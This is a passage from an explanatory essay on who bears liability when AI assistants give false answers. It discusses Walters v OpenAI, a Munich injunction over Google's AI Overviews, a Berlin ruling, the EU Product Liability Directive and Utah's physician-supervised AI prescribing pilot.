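According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters also argued that because OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, a user would reasonably believe its output was meant to be factual. The argument failed, but it may get stronger. It is hard for a company to promote a product as a source of answers and also maintain that no reasonable person would believe them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*,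 doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust assistants more.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025), a US think tank, defends the outcome, arguing that the ruling encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and reduce errors, and that someone defamed in a newspaper would have a better chance of suing the newspaper. This seems right for journalists, who can check a claim and choose whether to print it, but it is less convincing for the many readers who are neither trained nor paid to investigate claims.

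### "Users can check the links"

A year later, a German court considered those ordinary readers. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for the publisher Verlagshaus24. Those who searched for the two together saw an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion and falsely linked the publisher to companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

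On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Google had argued that users could see from the links that the overview was based on other people's pages, could check those pages, and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The overview was Google's own statement. It answered the question in its own words, added advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
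- The possibility of refuting a statement through further research doesn't normally release its author from liability. German press law already applies this to headlines that make sense alone, because some readers look only at the front page.
- The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.
- If everyone had to verify every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

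An overview saves time mostly because users don't have to read the sources, so users who follow an instruction to verify it lose most of that saving.

The court also thought that Google could check its own overview by comparing the text with the pages it was based on. This reasoning applies the third premise of the charge. By contrast, search engines in Germany have long had limited liability for the pages they link to, partly because they can't investigate millions of strangers' claims. Google also raised the refusal objection, saying that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google had not substantiated this.

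The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), suggests that the error could be corrected. After the publisher complained, searches began to return a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the kind of dubious company it had been mixed up with. Google attributed the change to a machine learning update. The court still saw a risk that the old claims would return, and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent this.

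The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich court found none in the overview. The Georgia court considered a reader in Riehl's position, while the Munich court considered users in general. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, but the German publisher sought an injunction to stop the claims, and that kind of injunction requires no fault. A more prominent disclaimer might have weakened one of the Munich court's reasons, but it wouldn't have changed who wrote the text or who could most easily compare it with its sources.

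The judgment is an interim injunction, which German courts can grant on less evidence than a full trial requires. Google avoided an injunction on two of the disputed claims, but each violation of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. In June, Google said it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It repeated in a statement to The Decoder that "people can dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

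Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a view closer to Google's. A perfume company had sued because AI Overviews named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that an average user would recognise the overview as a summary of other websites, so Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers this approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage companies to restrict too much.

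SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the Berlin and Munich decisions. In Berlin, a link supported each statement in the overview, while in Munich some claims had no source. On this reading, a provider can point to its links in its defence when they support the answer. Liability would then depend on whether the answer is grounded in its sources. Providers can test for this, and many AI Overviews have failed such tests. A higher court may soon clarify the matter, because a related case from Hamm can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*.

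### When the person harmed is not the user

Moffatt both read the chatbot's answer and lost money. Walters and the German publisher neither asked the question nor read the reply, so a disclaimer addressed to the reader gives people in their position no chance to protect themselves.

A reader's check can help a third party, as Riehl's helped Walters, but it doesn't correct what other readers believe. Suppose 1,000 people see a false claim that a publisher cheats its customers. If 300 of them check it and all find that it is false, the other 700 still believe it. The publisher can't make those 700 check, and may never learn who they are.

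The readers also have little reason to check. A customer who wrongly avoids one publisher can buy a similar book from another, so ten minutes of checking would benefit them almost not at all. By the cost-benefit rule introduced earlier, each reader is right not to check, although the publisher bears most of the loss.

Terms of use don't solve this either. OpenAI sensibly forbids users to rely on output about a person for decisions that could materially affect them, such as whether to give them a job, a loan or a home. But an applicant rejected for a flat because of an invented criminal record was not a party to those terms, and probably doesn't know that the landlord used ChatGPT. Nor could the applicant turn to the websites the answer drew on if none of them made the claim, a gap that worried the Munich court.

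The argument against relying on user verification is stronger for third parties than for users, because third parties didn't choose the assistant, gain nothing from the answer, and never agreed to bear the risk.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Product liability law dealt with inattentive users long before AI existed. American law can treat a power saw sold without a blade guard as defective if a guard would have been cheap and practical. This can be so even if a sticker tells users to keep their fingers away and a perfectly careful user would never be hurt.

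The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of US law, says that when a manufacturer can reasonably remove a risk by design, a warning that leaves much of that risk in place is not an adequate substitute. Some users will never see the warning, others will be distracted, and others won't be motivated to follow it. When no safer design is practical, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

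That last condition matters for assistants because nobody knows how to build one that never makes a mistake. Under the principle, a wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect, and the focus is on specific improvements the provider could have made, such as checking whether links support an answer, showing the log of a test the assistant says it ran, or asking about kidney disease before discussing ibuprofen. If such a measure is cheap and effective, having told users to verify is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

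The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date, adopts much the same view of warnings. It states in its introductory recitals that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Three of its other provisions matter for AI:

- **Software.** The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.
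- **Proof.** The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.
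- **Exclusion clauses.** A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive. This rule carries over from the 1985 directive that the new one replaces. A clause such as "sole risk" or a $100 cap has no effect on these claims.

A person injured by an AI system can't read its logs, but the directive's rules on proof give courts a way to make the company produce them. Access to such evidence is one of the conditions for verification that users most often lack.

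However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. The directive could apply if an AI agent deleted someone's family photographs. It would not help Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial, or Walters, who complained of harm to his reputation.

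It is also somewhat unclear whether product liability covers injuries caused by bad advice. The recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice rather than the physical newspaper.

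A provider could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is like the newspaper's horseradish tip. An injured user could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's software generated the dose, so the error is a malfunction of the product. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that the software is meant to produce correct answers, but courts have not yet settled the question.

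The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so a company could point to its disclaimer and argue that the user was careless not to check. Whether that argument is fair depends on the same four conditions. It is reasonable to expect a user to notice that a recipe contains an ingredient they know they are allergic to, but not to recognise a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug.

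### Giving the check to someone who can do it

A pilot scheme in Utah assigns the checking to a physician instead of the user. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The physician checks its decisions in three stages.

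| Stage | What the physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | Stop a mistake before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterward | Correct a mistake, perhaps after the patient has started treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Detect recurring problems, but miss many single mistakes |

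A patient with acne can't easily tell whether a cream is the right one. A physician has the training to judge the choice and, in the first stage, the authority to block it. The narrow list of treatments also limits the harm from errors that get through. In product liability law, design measures like this are preferred to warnings.

OpenAI's *Service Terms* similarly require professionals who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and exercise independent judgement about each patient. This instruction makes more sense than one under an ordinary chat box, because its readers are trained to follow it. But even a trained doctor with two minutes per patient may approve whatever appears on the screen, so Green's demand for evidence that oversight works applies to physicians too.

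Loosening the review in stages saves physicians' time as evidence accumulates, but 100 patients is a small sample. Even if none of them receives a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3%, since a system that bad would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. After 500 cases without such an error, the rate could still be about 0.6%. Either rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but even 0.6% would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

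The weekly sample can also expose a pattern that no single patient could see, such as the same cream for nearly everyone.
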